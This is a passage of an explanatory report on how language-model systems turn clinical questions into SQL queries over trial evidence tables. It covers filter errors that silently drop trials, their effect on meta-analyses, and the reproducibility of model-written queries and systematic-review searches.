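Company data give a rough idea of how common wrong filters are. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified 982 failed queries by Qwen 3.6 Max, a 2026 model, by main error. The main error in 54.6% was a wrong filter, such as a missing or unnecessary condition, a wrong value or a wrong field. Another 14.4% covered the wrong range of data, such as the wrong reporting period, and 10.0% calculated totals or averages incorrectly.

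The proportions may differ on a trial table, because most of the EntSQL questions depend on a company's private rules. The best system answered only 15.9% of the questions correctly when it had the documents explaining those rules. But *UniQL* (2026) also found that, for most of the database types it compares, most failures involved either values and filters or the wrong tables and fields.

### Errors in queries for clinical data

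*Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application* (Far, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tested a chatbot on a table of 2,420 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of liver cancer. Two members of the team who often worked with the data wrote 30 questions, and a data scientist wrote the reference answers.

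The team built two versions of the chatbot, both with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One received a description of every field, and the other searched for the fields whose names or values seemed closest to the question. The first version wrote a correct query for 19 of the 30 questions (63%, 95% confidence interval 45% to 80%) and the second for 16 (53%, 34% to 72%). With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

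| error | version with field descriptions | version with field search |
|---|---|---|
| wrong field | 5 | 7 |
| misread an ambiguous question | 4 | 4 |
| returned no output | 2 | 7 |
| misinterpreted the question in some other way | 2 | 2 |
| compared groups incorrectly | 1 | 4 |
| failed to write a query, or invented part of it | 1 | 3 |
| wrong statistical calculation | 1 | 1 |
| number too far from the reference | 1 | 1 |

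(The errors add up to more than the number of wrong answers, so some answers had several.)

One question was about the median MELD 3.0 score of patients over 70 listed for a transplant. MELD measures how severe a patient's liver disease is. The version with field search used the score at the time of the transplant, but Far and colleagues consider the earlier score more appropriate for patients on the waiting list. Both fields contain MELD scores, so either would give a believable median.

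The two queries for this question share another possible error. Both filter only for patients over 70, without checking whether they were listed for a transplant. This doesn't matter if everyone in the table was listed, but a reader can't tell from the median alone whether they were.

Another question required comparing patients over and under 70. The version with field descriptions produced a query that Far and colleagues accepted as valid. It labels a patient "Over 70" if the age is above 70 and "Under 70" otherwise. The "Under 70" group therefore includes patients who are exactly 70. It also includes patients whose age is missing, because a comparison with a missing value is never true. The missing value in the fictional table removes trial D from the answer, whereas a missing age here would put a patient in the wrong group.

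Better documentation can reduce errors like these. *DataAtlas* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes descriptions of a database's fields. With these descriptions, exact match on a clinical dataset rose from 52% to 88%, and the results were the same in all ten runs.

Hospital researchers also need queries that apply a phenotype, which here means a rule for finding patients with a certain condition. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave published rules for five conditions to two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. For each condition, each model wrote one query from the full document, one from the text alone and one from the diagrams alone, for a total of 30 queries. The models had to check and correct their work twice, once before writing the SQL and once after.

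All 30 queries ran after minor fixes. Two experts then reviewed them and found errors such as these:

| error | example | likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| altered case logic | o3 accepted a single diagnosis or test result as enough for autoimmune disease, although the rule requires repeated diagnoses | includes people without the disease |
| incomplete concept set | Opus 4.1 left out many of the diagnosis and laboratory codes for acute kidney injury | misses patients |
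| wrong threshold | Opus 4.1 required creatinine of at least three times the patient's normal level, although the rule says more than three times | puts patients at exactly three times in the wrong stage |
| invented conditions | Opus 4.1 added autoimmune diseases that were not in the rule and omitted many that were | includes some patients wrongly and misses others |
| missing exclusion | o3 did not exclude people with very high triglycerides from inherited high cholesterol | includes people who may not have the condition |

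A concept set is the list of codes that stand for one clinical idea, such as all the codes for a disease. A query with an incomplete list has the same fault as the kidney cancer query that accepts "Renal cell" but not "RCC". It misses patients if the list is used to include them, and returns too many if the list is used to exclude them, as could happen with o3's incomplete list of cholesterol-lowering statins.

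The queries were best when the documentation was explicit and much worse when the models had only diagrams. Yan and colleagues did not report how often each error occurred or compare the selected patients with a group confirmed from medical charts, so their study shows which errors can occur but not how many patients a typical query would misclassify.

Older models made similar mistakes. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* tested how well models such as GPT-4 could turn trial eligibility criteria into queries for hospital records. The system matched 48.5% of clinical concepts correctly and failed completely at converting units.

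### Why missed trials are harder to notice

If a query leaves out the phase condition, trial F appears in the answer. A clinician who sees "phase 2" next to it can cross it off, but the kidney cancer query returns only the record and trial names. A simple precaution is to show every field that the query filters on. FD-SCoPE does this by default when the question doesn't specify which fields to return.

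There is no equivalent precaution for trial C, because returning more fields only adds detail about the trials that met the query's conditions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues make a similar argument about derived attributes: a reader can correct a wrong label shown next to the value it came from, but can't see that a trial is missing from the answer.

A specialist might notice that a well-known trial is missing from the table. That is less likely if the trial is recent or obscure, or if the clinician is using the table because they don't know the field well. If the answer is only a number, the clinician can't see which trials were wrongly included or missed.

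Reviewers can also miss a wrongly included trial, even though it is there for them to check. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 847 evidence syntheses that contained retracted trials. Of these, 324 (38.3%) were published after at least one of the trials had been retracted. Some were probably already close to publication when the retraction was announced, but in others the reviewers could have found the retraction by looking it up.

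### What a missing trial can do to a conclusion

Suppose the clinician wants to combine the kidney cancer trials in a meta-analysis. The usual measure for survival is the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients die in two groups. A ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. Reviewers combine the logarithms of the ratios and give more weight to the more precise trials. The results below are invented.

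| trial | log hazard ratio | standard error | hazard ratio | weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 100 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 69.4 |
| C | +0.15 | 0.10 | 1.16 | 100 |

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, and the pooled result is the weighted average:

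- pooled log hazard ratio = sum of (weight × log hazard ratio) ÷ sum of weights
- standard error = 1 ÷ square root of the sum of weights

For trials A and B, the weighted average is (−30 − 13.9) ÷ 169.4, or −0.259, with a standard error of 0.077. This corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.77. Adding trial C brings the average to −0.107 and the hazard ratio to 0.90.

| trials in the meta-analysis | pooled hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
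|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.77 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.01 |
| A counted twice, and B | 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.86 |

Without trial C, the treatment appears to reduce the death rate by 23%, and the confidence interval excludes 1. With trial C, the estimated reduction is 10% and the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Counting the three returned records as three trials (last row) narrows the interval even though there is no new evidence. That row assumes that trial A's follow-up reported the same result.

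Leaving out trial C also hides disagreement between the trials. Trials A and B agree closely, so a reviewer who saw only those two would have no reason to suspect a problem. With trial C, the results differ much more than chance would explain, and I², a common measure of such disagreement, rises from 0% to 82%. A reviewer who saw this would look for a reason and would probably switch to a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between trials. One standard version of that model gives a hazard ratio of 0.89 with a much wider interval, from 0.67 to 1.18.

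Real reviews are usually less sensitive than this. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, recalculated the main meta-analysis in 2,512 Cochrane reviews after removing the studies that various shortcuts would miss. They measured effects as odds ratios because the outcomes were yes-or-no.

| studies kept | share of all studies | odds ratio changed by 20% or more, or no data left | statistical significance changed, or no data left |
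|---|---|---|---|
| those listed in PubMed | 88.6% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| those with at least 50 people | 77.3% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| those from the last 20 years | 77.1% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| the largest trial only | 15.6% | 44.7% | 18.6% |

The typical meta-analysis had only four studies, so losing one could matter a great deal. But Marshall and colleagues point out that a review that loses all its data is unlikely to mislead anyone. With those cases excluded, keeping only the studies in PubMed changed the statistical significance of just 2.6% of the meta-analyses.

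These figures may understate the harm from a wrong filter. The studies missing from PubMed tended to have weaker methods, but a query that overlooks an abbreviation can drop any trial, including the largest. Marshall and colleagues also looked only at each review's main result. They cite an earlier study of 60 Cochrane reviews in which less thorough searches were likely to change the conclusions in 8% to 27% of cases. They also cite a survey in which guideline developers and policymakers said they would typically accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer from a faster review.

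Researchers have also tested the reverse by adding trials that reviews had missed. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* looked at 101 reviews whose authors had not searched any trial register. Registers contained further eligible trials for 63 of them, but only 20 reviews gained a trial that could contribute to a meta-analysis. The results of those 20 did not change on average, although changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

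*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a system that redid and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people had checked the data, two reviews had newly significant results and one had lost its significance. Because the system also updated the reviews, some of the added studies may have been too recent for the original reviews to include.

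A trial can also be missing from the table itself, in which case no query will find it. *Validation of the global resource of eczema trials (GREAT database)* reports that when researchers compared a database of eczema trials with published reviews, 7 of 88 trials were missing from it by mistake. Two of the seven were further publications of trials that the database already included. Without another of the seven, one Cochrane review might have drawn weaker conclusions about side effects.

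### Whether exact filters are to blame

Most of the errors on the fictional table come from conditions that are too literal. A person or any current language model can recognize "RCC" as kidney cancer, so it might seem safer to have the model read the records and select the ones that belong.

Research on literature screening gives this idea some support. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* reports that models wrongly rejected studies because they applied the inclusion criteria too strictly. Human reviewers are more lenient at this stage. When the researchers relaxed the wording of the criteria, sensitivity rose to 0.98, though with a wide confidence interval (0.74 to 1.00). In screening, however, someone later reads the full text of the selected studies and can remove any that don't belong.

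Letting the model choose the records made the results worse on IOTOX. Roy Choudhury and colleagues compared several approaches, all using the same model, on their 1,500 questions about derived attributes. To answer these questions, a system must first find the right trials and then work out something the table doesn't record.

| how the system chose the trial records | sensitivity | positive predictive value | exactly the right records |
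|---|---|---|---|
| SQL query (FD-SCoPE) | 99.3 | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| filter planned by the model (BlendSQL style) | 97.0 | 87.0 | 76.6 |
| program written by the model | 94.4 | 82.7 | 70.9 |
| model read the whole table | 90.5 | 74.4 | 46.1 |
| model read the 40 records most similar to the question | 87.6 | 75.8 | 44.0 |

The two approaches in which the model read the records had the lowest sensitivity and the lowest positive predictive value, so their greater flexibility did not produce more complete answers. The last approach is also limited by design to finding at most 40 relevant records.

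These systems differ in other ways, so the team ran a more controlled test on 304 of the questions. They kept FD-SCoPE the same, except that the model, rather than a query, chose the records. The share of questions with exactly the right records fell from 87.5% to 53.0%. F1 for the derived values fell from 78.0% to 67.6%, a difference of 10.4 points (95% confidence interval, 8.2 to 12.7). The original system scored higher on 121 questions and lower on one.

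This is strong evidence for queries, at least on this table and with this model.

Queries did much worse on the 1,500 questions about recorded fields. FD-SCoPE's sensitivity was 67.4% on these questions, compared with 99.3% on derived attributes, even though it used the same table and model. Judging by the paper's example questions, one possible reason is that queries about recorded fields need more conditions, and an error in any of them can make the query miss trials. The example about a derived attribute asks for the drug classes in small cell lung cancer trials, so the query needs only one condition to find the trials. The example about recorded fields asks for trials of a certain drug class, in a certain lung cancer, that began in 2018 or later, which takes three conditions.

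The averages also show that the two sets of questions failed in different ways. FD-SCoPE found exactly the right records for 63.3% of the recorded-field questions, so its sensitivity on each of those was 100%. Its average sensitivity across all the recorded-field questions was 67.4%, so it must have averaged only about 11% on the rest. When a query failed, it usually missed nearly all the right records, although some of these failures may come from questions that don't match their reference queries.

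For derived attributes, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 96% but a positive predictive value of only about 35% on the questions that failed. Those answers contained almost all the right trials but also many wrong ones, which a careful reader might notice.

The results on derived attributes suggest that the risk comes from conditions nobody has checked against the table, not from exactness itself. A database applies a condition to every record, whether or not the condition is right. The kidney cancer query loses trial C because it requires the cancer type to equal "Renal cell". That condition is visible in the query, so someone who knows how the table labels kidney cancer can correct it.

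## What can be reproduced: the result, the query and the way it was written

Anyone who doubts the answer to the kidney cancer question can run the query again. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues see this as an advantage of their system, FD-NL2SQL, over one that only answers in words, and call executable SQL "inherently reproducible". The saved query will almost always give the same answer on the same data, but running it on an updated table or asking the model the question again may give a different one.

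### Repeating the kidney cancer question

The obvious query returns R1, R2 and R3 every time it runs on an unchanged copy of the fictional table, because the database tests the same conditions on the same eight records without involving the model. The query also misses trial C every time, so a reproducible answer can still be wrong.

A few kinds of query can return different results when rerun on the same data. SQL's LIMIT sets the maximum number of rows to return. With LIMIT 2 at the end, the kidney cancer query returns two of its three records, but without an ORDER BY to sort them, the database can return any two. FD-NL2SQL logs a warning about queries that use LIMIT without ORDER BY. A query that calculates patients' ages from the current date can also give a different answer a year later.

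A living evidence table is meant to change, and even a small edit can affect the answer. Each row below shows a single change to the original table.

| change to the table | trials the saved query returns |
|---|---|
| none | A, B |
| reviewers add trial H, a phase 3 trial of a PD-1 inhibitor in renal cell cancer with 550 people | A, B, H |
| reviewers change trial C's cancer type from "RCC" to "Renal cell" | A, B, C |
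| reviewers find that trial D enrolled 610 people and fill in the blank | A, B, D |
| reviewers change "PD1" to "PD-1" throughout | none |

Reviewers update the table because adding trial H, relabelling trial C and completing trial D's record all improve the answer. Changing the spelling of "PD1" makes the query useless, although no fact about any trial has changed. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue against fixed prompts because the columns, values and conventions of trial databases change over time. The same changes also limit what a saved query can reproduce.

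If the colleague asks the model again, it might replace the condition on cancer type with this one:

```sql
"cancer type" IN ('Renal cell', 'RCC')
```

The answer is now trials A, B and C. It is better than the original answer but differs from it, and without both queries nobody could tell why. The model might instead write a query that lists the conditions in a different order but returns exactly the same records. The result is then reproducible even though the query text is not.

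*Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from the US National Academies, under which work is reproducible if the same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results. A saved query run on saved data meets this standard, so the claim about SQL is fair if someone has kept both, but it doesn't extend to the model that wrote the query.

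### Why reviewers publish their searches

Medical librarians have dealt with the same problem for decades. A Boolean query in PubMed, like an SQL query, consists of explicit conditions that a database applies exactly. Reviewers usually publish these queries, and other researchers have tried to rerun them.

The search determines which studies a review can draw on. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) point out in *PRISMA-S* that readers who can't follow how reviewers searched may suspect them of bias. A published search also saves work when the review needs an update and lets others find mistakes. MacFarlane, Russell-Rose and Shokraneh (2021) cite three studies in *Search Strategy Formulation for Systematic Reviews* that found faults in 73%, 90% and 93% of published searches. Typical mistakes include misspellings, missing synonyms and OR in place of AND.

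PRISMA-S is a 16-item checklist that extends PRISMA, the most widely used guideline for reporting systematic reviews. Among other things, reviewers should report:

- every database they searched, and the platform they used to search it
- the full search for each database, "copied and pasted exactly as run"
- any limits, such as language or publication date
- the date of the last search
- the number of records each database returned
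- any peer review of the search.

The platform matters because the same query text can mean different things on different platforms. MacFarlane and colleagues give the example of NEAR/5, which allows up to five words between two search terms in Web of Science but only four in Embase.

Many reviews fall well short of this standard. Koffel and Rethlefsen (2016), in *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews*, examined 272 reviews published in 2012 in leading paediatrics, cardiology and surgery journals. Only 33% gave a full search and 22% gave the date. By their criteria, 22% had at least one reproducible search, and 13% had one for every database. Reporting was somewhat better in *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses*, where 37 of 99 meta-analyses of psychological treatments gave every detail needed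 to repeat the electronic search.

Both studies judged the searches by what the reviewers reported. In the 2023 study, Rethlefsen and colleagues instead ran the database searches from a random sample of 100 reviews, 453 searches in all.

| what the team could do | searches | share of all 453 |
|---|---|---|
| attempt a rerun from the published details | 291 | 64.2% |
| run the search | 274 | 60.5% |
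| compare the number of results with the original number | 88 | 19.4% |
| get within 10% of the original number | 47 | 10.4% |
| get exactly the original number | 3 | 0.7% |

Only one of the 100 reviews was reproducible for all its databases.

The team could not compare most of the searches outside the 10.4% with the originals, so those searches did not necessarily give different results. Often the reviewers had not reported how many records they found, or an expert had to fill gaps in the search before it would run. Of the 88 searches the team could compare, 47 (53%) came within 10% of the original number of records. But six differed by more than 1,000%, and even two searches with the same number of results may have found different articles.

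The team limited the reruns to records that entered each database by the original search date, as far as the database allowed. This removes new articles but can't undo changes to old ones. In the fictional table, a date limit would remove trial H from the answer but not restore trial C's old label. The team also excluded reviews that had searched only PubMed before May 2020, because PubMed changed its structure that month.

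### The dispute over ChatGPT's Boolean queries

People wrote the searches in those studies. When a model writes the search, researchers can also test whether it would write the same one again, or at least one that works as well. Three studies have tested this with largely the same prompts and collections of reviews, and got very different results.

Wang, Scells and colleagues ran the earliest of the three studies, *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023). They gave ChatGPT the titles of published reviews, asked it for PubMed queries, and compared the results of each query with the articles that the original reviewers had judged relevant. The titles came from CLEF TAR, a collection of 72 reviews of diagnostic tests, and the Seed collection, which had 40 review topics. Each Seed topic came with a few "seed studies", relevant articles that the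 searchers already knew about when they started.

On CLEF TAR, the prompt that produced the most sensitive queries included an example of a good query. Those queries had an average sensitivity of 0.504, compared with 0.832 for the queries people had written. ChatGPT's queries had a higher positive predictive value (0.075 against 0.021), so reviewers would have fewer irrelevant articles to read. Wang and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was better suited to rapid reviews, which can tolerate some missed studies.

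The same prompt reached a sensitivity of 0.129 on the Seed collection, compared with 0.517 for a four-step "guided" prompt. The guided prompt had ChatGPT pick terms from a seed study, sort them into categories, combine them into a query and refine it. Even with the same seed study, its sensitivity on some topics ranged from 0 to 1 between runs, so one query might find every relevant article and the next might find none.

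Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat this work in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and several smaller models, and ran most prompts with five or ten random seeds. (A random seed is a number that is supposed to fix a model's random choices, and is unrelated to seed studies.) Their best sensitivity on CLEF TAR was 0.150. On the Seed collection, several models beat ChatGPT's earlier scores with single prompts, but none got above 0.125 with the guided prompt. The team called its results "neither reproducible nor reliable" enough for systematic reviews.

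Reproduction was difficult partly because the 2023 paper gave the prompts but not the code, the model version or the method for extracting each query from ChatGPT's reply. Staudinger and colleagues had to infer from the paper's submission date that the model was GPT-3.5. They also found duplicates in the Seed collection, which seems to contain only 34 different reviews.

The studies also handled malformed queries differently. In 2023, Wang and colleagues discarded them and asked ChatGPT for new ones. Staudinger and colleagues did not replace them, and 1,771 of their 11,200 queries (16%) had misplaced brackets.

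The original team responded in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025). They tested ten models and checked every query before scoring it. Brackets and operators had to be used correctly, and PubMed had to return between one and one million articles. If a query failed, the model tried again, up to 20 times. The table compares average sensitivity in the three studies. The 2024 and 2025 columns are for the same version of GPT-3.5.

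| collection and prompt | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF TAR, one-sentence prompt | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.342 | 0.844 |
| CLEF TAR, prompt with an example | 0.504 | 0.139 | 0.511 | 0.844 |
| Seed collection, one-sentence prompt | 0.053 | 0.148 | 0.305 | 0.724 |
| Seed collection, guided prompt | 0.517 | 0.035 | 0.644 | 0.724 |

(The last column uses the 2025 figures, which differ slightly from the 2023 ones.)

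The 2025 paper attributes most of the gap to the missing check on queries and, for the guided prompt, to the choice of seed study. The 2024 study had also required some models to return their queries in JSON, a structured text format, but this mattered little. With GPT-3.5, the prompt with an example scored 0.511 in plain text, 0.556 in JSON and 0.541 in JSON with separate system instructions. For a small Mistral model, the corresponding scores were 0.483, 0.391 and 0.583. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the Mistral scores vary too much to rule out a real effect.

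A large effect from checking is plausible because a query that PubMed can't interpret finds nothing and scores zero. But this comparison is between two studies that also differed in other ways, and those differences may have contributed.

The score of 0.644 for the guided prompt is also optimistic, because the researchers chose the seed study that worked best for each topic, which they could do only because they already knew the relevant articles. When they instead combined the queries from all the seed studies, sensitivity rose to 0.736, slightly higher than for the queries people wrote. But positive predictive value fell to 0.0002, compared with 0.034 for people's queries, so reviewers would have had to read far more irrelevant articles.

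A valid query can still miss the studies a review needs. For a review of rabies vaccination, GPT-4 and two other models wrote queries that required each article to be a systematic review or meta-analysis, and these found none of the relevant studies. The models probably took the requirement from the review's title, which ended with "A systematic review and dose-response meta-analysis", and applied it to the studies the review was looking for. Given the same prompt, OpenAI's o1 wrote a query with a sensitivity of 0.816, and a person's query reached 0.947.

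o1 was the best model for most prompts, and its highest sensitivity on CLEF TAR was 0.655. It dates from 2024, so current models may do better. But both collections are public, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have been trained on the reviews. If so, some of the improvement would not carry over to a new review.

Work from 2026 has not settled the question. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a model splits the review question into parts, looks for synonyms and builds a query from them. The paper describes the resulting searches as transparent and reproducible. Saving the steps should make a search easier to follow, but each request to the model is another point where a second run can differ from the first. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026), which offers a new set of published queries for testing,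 still lists the reliability and reproducibility of automated methods as open questions.

### Why the same question can produce different queries

A language model writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Before choosing, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1.

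Suppose the model has just written "cancer type" in the kidney cancer query. It assigns a 70% probability to "=", which leads to a condition that accepts only "Renal cell", and 30% to "IN", which leads to one that also accepts "RCC".

| temperature | probability of "=" | probability of "IN" | chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 26% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

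At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead. The model should then write the same query every time, but it sometimes doesn't, because computers round the results of their calculations and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. A server that handles many people's requests together may use a different order when it is busy. The effect is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the software picks. The rest of the query may then differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

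Staudinger and colleagues note that fixing the random seed in OpenAI's and Mistral's services does not guarantee identical output.

They also give an example of how much search results can vary with the model version and output format. For a review of thyroid cancer found at autopsy, they used the same basic prompt, the same random seed and temperature 0 with three versions of GPT-3.5, two of them in both plain text and JSON. The five queries returned between 3 and 370 articles, while the original reviewers' query returned 198. Each query came from a different combination of model version and format, so the example doesn't show how often repeated runs of one model differ at temperature 0. Such differences may be rare on simple tasks, since all ten runs in the DataAtlas study agreed.

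Zabaleta and Lin (2026) warn in *PRISMA-LLM* that a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, may also change after a review that relied on it is published. In their analysis of 888 papers on automating reviews, 84.1% of language-model use involved only proprietary models and 4.9% only open-weight ones. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, such as the Qwen model behind FD-SCoPE, but not of a hosted model that the provider withdraws.

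A model update doesn't necessarily make the queries worse. With one prompt on CLEF TAR, Staudinger and colleagues got a sensitivity of 0.150 from one version of GPT-3.5 and 0.027 from a later one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues replaced invalid queries and got 0.414 from the earlier version and 0.465 from the later one. The later version may have scored lower in the first study because it produced more queries that PubMed could not use.

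The examples in the prompt can matter as much as the model. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues replaced their example of a good query with one from a related review. Sensitivity fell from 0.504 to 0.418 on CLEF TAR and from 0.129 to 0.016 on the Seed collection. This is a particular concern for systems like FD-SCoPE, which look up approved examples for each question. As experts approve more queries, the system may select different examples, so the same question could later produce a different query even if the model and its instructions haven't changed.

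The published results for FD-SCoPE don't show how large these effects are. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used temperature 0 for every system except one, which depends on random sampling, and ran each system once. FD-SCoPE's exact-match score of 58.9% has a 95% confidence interval of 56.3% to 61.5%. That interval reflects how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. It doesn't include any variation from asking the same 1,500 questions again.

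At temperature 0, the average over 1,500 questions would probably change very little between runs, because the few answers that got better would mostly offset the few that got worse. A clinician who asks one question would need to know how often the answer to that question changes, which the average doesn't show. Researchers could measure this by asking each question several times and reporting how often the returned trials differ.

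### What to save with each answer

FD-SCoPE is a good example of record-keeping. It saved the steps behind each answer and the settings for the run. It also stored each of the language model's responses under a key made from the model's name, the full prompt and the settings. Anyone who repeats the analysis with these stored responses gets the same queries without running the model again. This reproduces the published numbers, but it doesn't test whether the model would write the same queries a second time.

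In its safety tests, the team also compared hashes of the database from before and after each run. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the contents of a file. If someone changes "RCC" to "Renal cell" in a single record, the hash changes. Because the old version of a table can't be recovered from its hash, reviewers who update a table should also keep dated copies.

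Zabaleta and Lin propose a reporting standard for reviews that use language models. For a system that relies on a prompt alone, reviewers would report the model, the prompts, the settings and the number of repetitions. For more complex systems, they would add the examples and the sources the system retrieves from. Together with PRISMA-S, this suggests a minimum record for a question to an evidence table:

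| what to save | for the kidney cancer question | what it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| question | the clinician's exact words | judging whether the query fits the question |
| query text | the complete SQL, exactly as run | running the query again |
| data version | a dated copy of the table, or at least its hash | checking whether the table has changed |
| date | the day the query ran | interpreting any condition that uses the current date |
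| model | its name and exact version | asking the same model again |
| settings | the temperature, random seed and full instructions | asking it in the same way |
| examples | the approved examples in the prompt | giving it the same guidance |

The query text and a copy of the table matter most, because anyone who has both can recover the answer even if the model is no longer available. It also helps to save the identifiers of the returned records, here R1, R2 and R3, so that a colleague who reruns the kidney cancer query on next year's table can see which trials have entered or left the answer. Many of the literature searches that Rethlefsen and colleagues reran had no original number of results to compare with.

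## From a question to separate conditions and stored values

Trial C is missing from the kidney cancer answer because the condition on cancer type covers only one of the two labels the table uses. FD-NL2SQL and FD-SCoPE start working on the conditions before the model writes any SQL. Decomposition splits the question into separate conditions, and grounding matches the words in each condition to a field and a value stored in the table.

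### Splitting the question into conditions

Both systems instruct the model to write one sub-question per condition, each with a field, a comparison and a value. The instructions use the question about colorectal cancer trials that had three or more arms and a multikinase inhibitor as the control. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show the model a good and a bad way to split it:

| good | bad |
|---|---|
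| Which trials have Cancer type = 'Colorectal'? | Find relevant colorectal studies. |
| Which trials have Number of arms >= 3? | Get trials with enough arms. |
| Which trials have Control arm = 'Multikinase inhibitor'? | Show NCT and Author. |

Each good sub-question translates directly into an SQL condition. In the bad list, "enough arms" is too vague to translate because it leaves out the number 3, and "Show NCT and Author" specifies output fields (NCT is the trial's registration number) rather than a filter. The bad list also omits the condition on the control arm, so a query built from it could return trials with any control treatment.

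FD-SCoPE allows up to six conditions per question. It combines the model's list of conditions with those that fixed rules extract from the question, then looks up approved examples for each condition.

The final query must contain exactly the conditions in the question. In FD-NL2SQL's version of this rule, a question with four independent conditions should lead to a query with four, unless some contradict or repeat each other. The rule is meant to prevent the dropped and added conditions that cause silent errors, but it is only an instruction that the model may not always follow.

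Splitting a question into separate conditions works for filters, but not for a question such as "Which trial was the largest for each cancer type?", because answering it requires comparing rows with each other.

### Matching words to stored values

"Which trials have cancer type = 'kidney cancer'?" has the right form, but no row in the fictional table has that value. To deal with this, FD-SCoPE builds a catalogue of the table's fields and all the values in them. Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe four ways of matching a phrase to the catalogue, which the system tries in this order:

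1. an exact match
2. a match that ignores differences in capital letters and spaces
3. a match through a prepared list of aliases, or alternative names
4. an approximate match, which accepts similar spellings.

An approximate match needs a similarity of at least 0.72 for a field name and 0.86 for a value, where 1 means identical. The system never uses approximate matching for trial names or identifiers, because two that differ by a single character can refer to different studies.

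The examples below show why. They use a common measure of similarity: twice the number of characters that two strings share in the same order, divided by the total number of characters in both. (FD-SCoPE may use another measure, which would give somewhat different numbers.)

| in the question | in the table | similarity | at a threshold of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| melanma | melanoma | 0.933 | accepts a correct match |
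| KEYNOTE-006 | KEYNOTE-002 | 0.909 | accepts the wrong trial |
| PD-1 | PD-L1 | 0.889 | accepts the wrong drug class |
| PD-1 | PD1 | 0.857 | rejects a correct match |

KEYNOTE-002 and KEYNOTE-006 both tested the PD-1 inhibitor pembrolizumab in melanoma, so a clinician might not notice if the system confused them. Registration numbers also have 11 characters, so two that differ in one digit have the same similarity as these trial names, 0.909.

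Drug classes carry the same risk, but the system still uses approximate matching for them. Its similarity measure ranks "PD-1" closer to "PD-L1" than to "PD1". An alias linking "PD-1" to "PD1" prevents the mistake because the system checks aliases first.

FD-NL2SQL also gives the model written instructions for choosing the right field: PD1 and PD-L1 belong in the field for drug class, while nivolumab, a particular PD-1 inhibitor, belongs in the field for drug names. For fields with a fixed set of categories, the model may use only values from a list.

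### The kidney cancer question

Suppose the alias list links "kidney cancer" to "Renal cell" and "PD-1" to "PD1". The question would then lead to these conditions:

| words in the question | field | stored value or comparison | how the system finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| kidney cancer | cancer type | Renal cell | alias |
| PD-1 inhibitor | drug class | PD1 | alias |
| phase 3 | phase | 3 | exact match |
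| more than 500 people | enrolled | > 500 | number taken from the question |

All four conditions use real fields, and every category exists in the table. But they produce the same query as before, which misses trial C. To recover it, the alias entry for "kidney cancer" must lead to both labels:

```sql
"cancer type" IN ('Renal cell', 'RCC')
```

This brings back trial C, but no alias can supply trial D's missing enrolment figure.

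An alias that turns "RCC" into "Renal cell" would not help, because it changes the clinician's words and not the label in the table. Even if the clinician typed "RCC", the system would find an exact match before it reached the aliases, and the query would return only trial C. The same question would therefore return either trials A and B or only trial C, depending on which name the clinician used.

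Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe FD-SCoPE as matching each condition to one stored value, so it might have to be changed to handle an alias with two values. Someone would also have to notice that both labels are in use. This would be quick on IOTOX, because Roy Chowdhury and colleagues count only 19 cancer types in the table, and an oncologist could read the whole list and mark the labels that mean the same thing.

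That is harder in a large database, and looking for similar spellings does little to help with abbreviations. *DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "state special school", which a database of schools stores as "SSS". Their system lets the model list the distinct values in a field and read the field's description before it decides what to search for. A model could also find "RCC" this way, if it keeps looking after finding "Renal cell".

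### Checks before the query runs

Before running a query, FD-SCoPE checks that it:

- only reads data and can't change it
- uses only the trial table
- uses valid field names and terms.

FD-NL2SQL has similar checks and a time limit.

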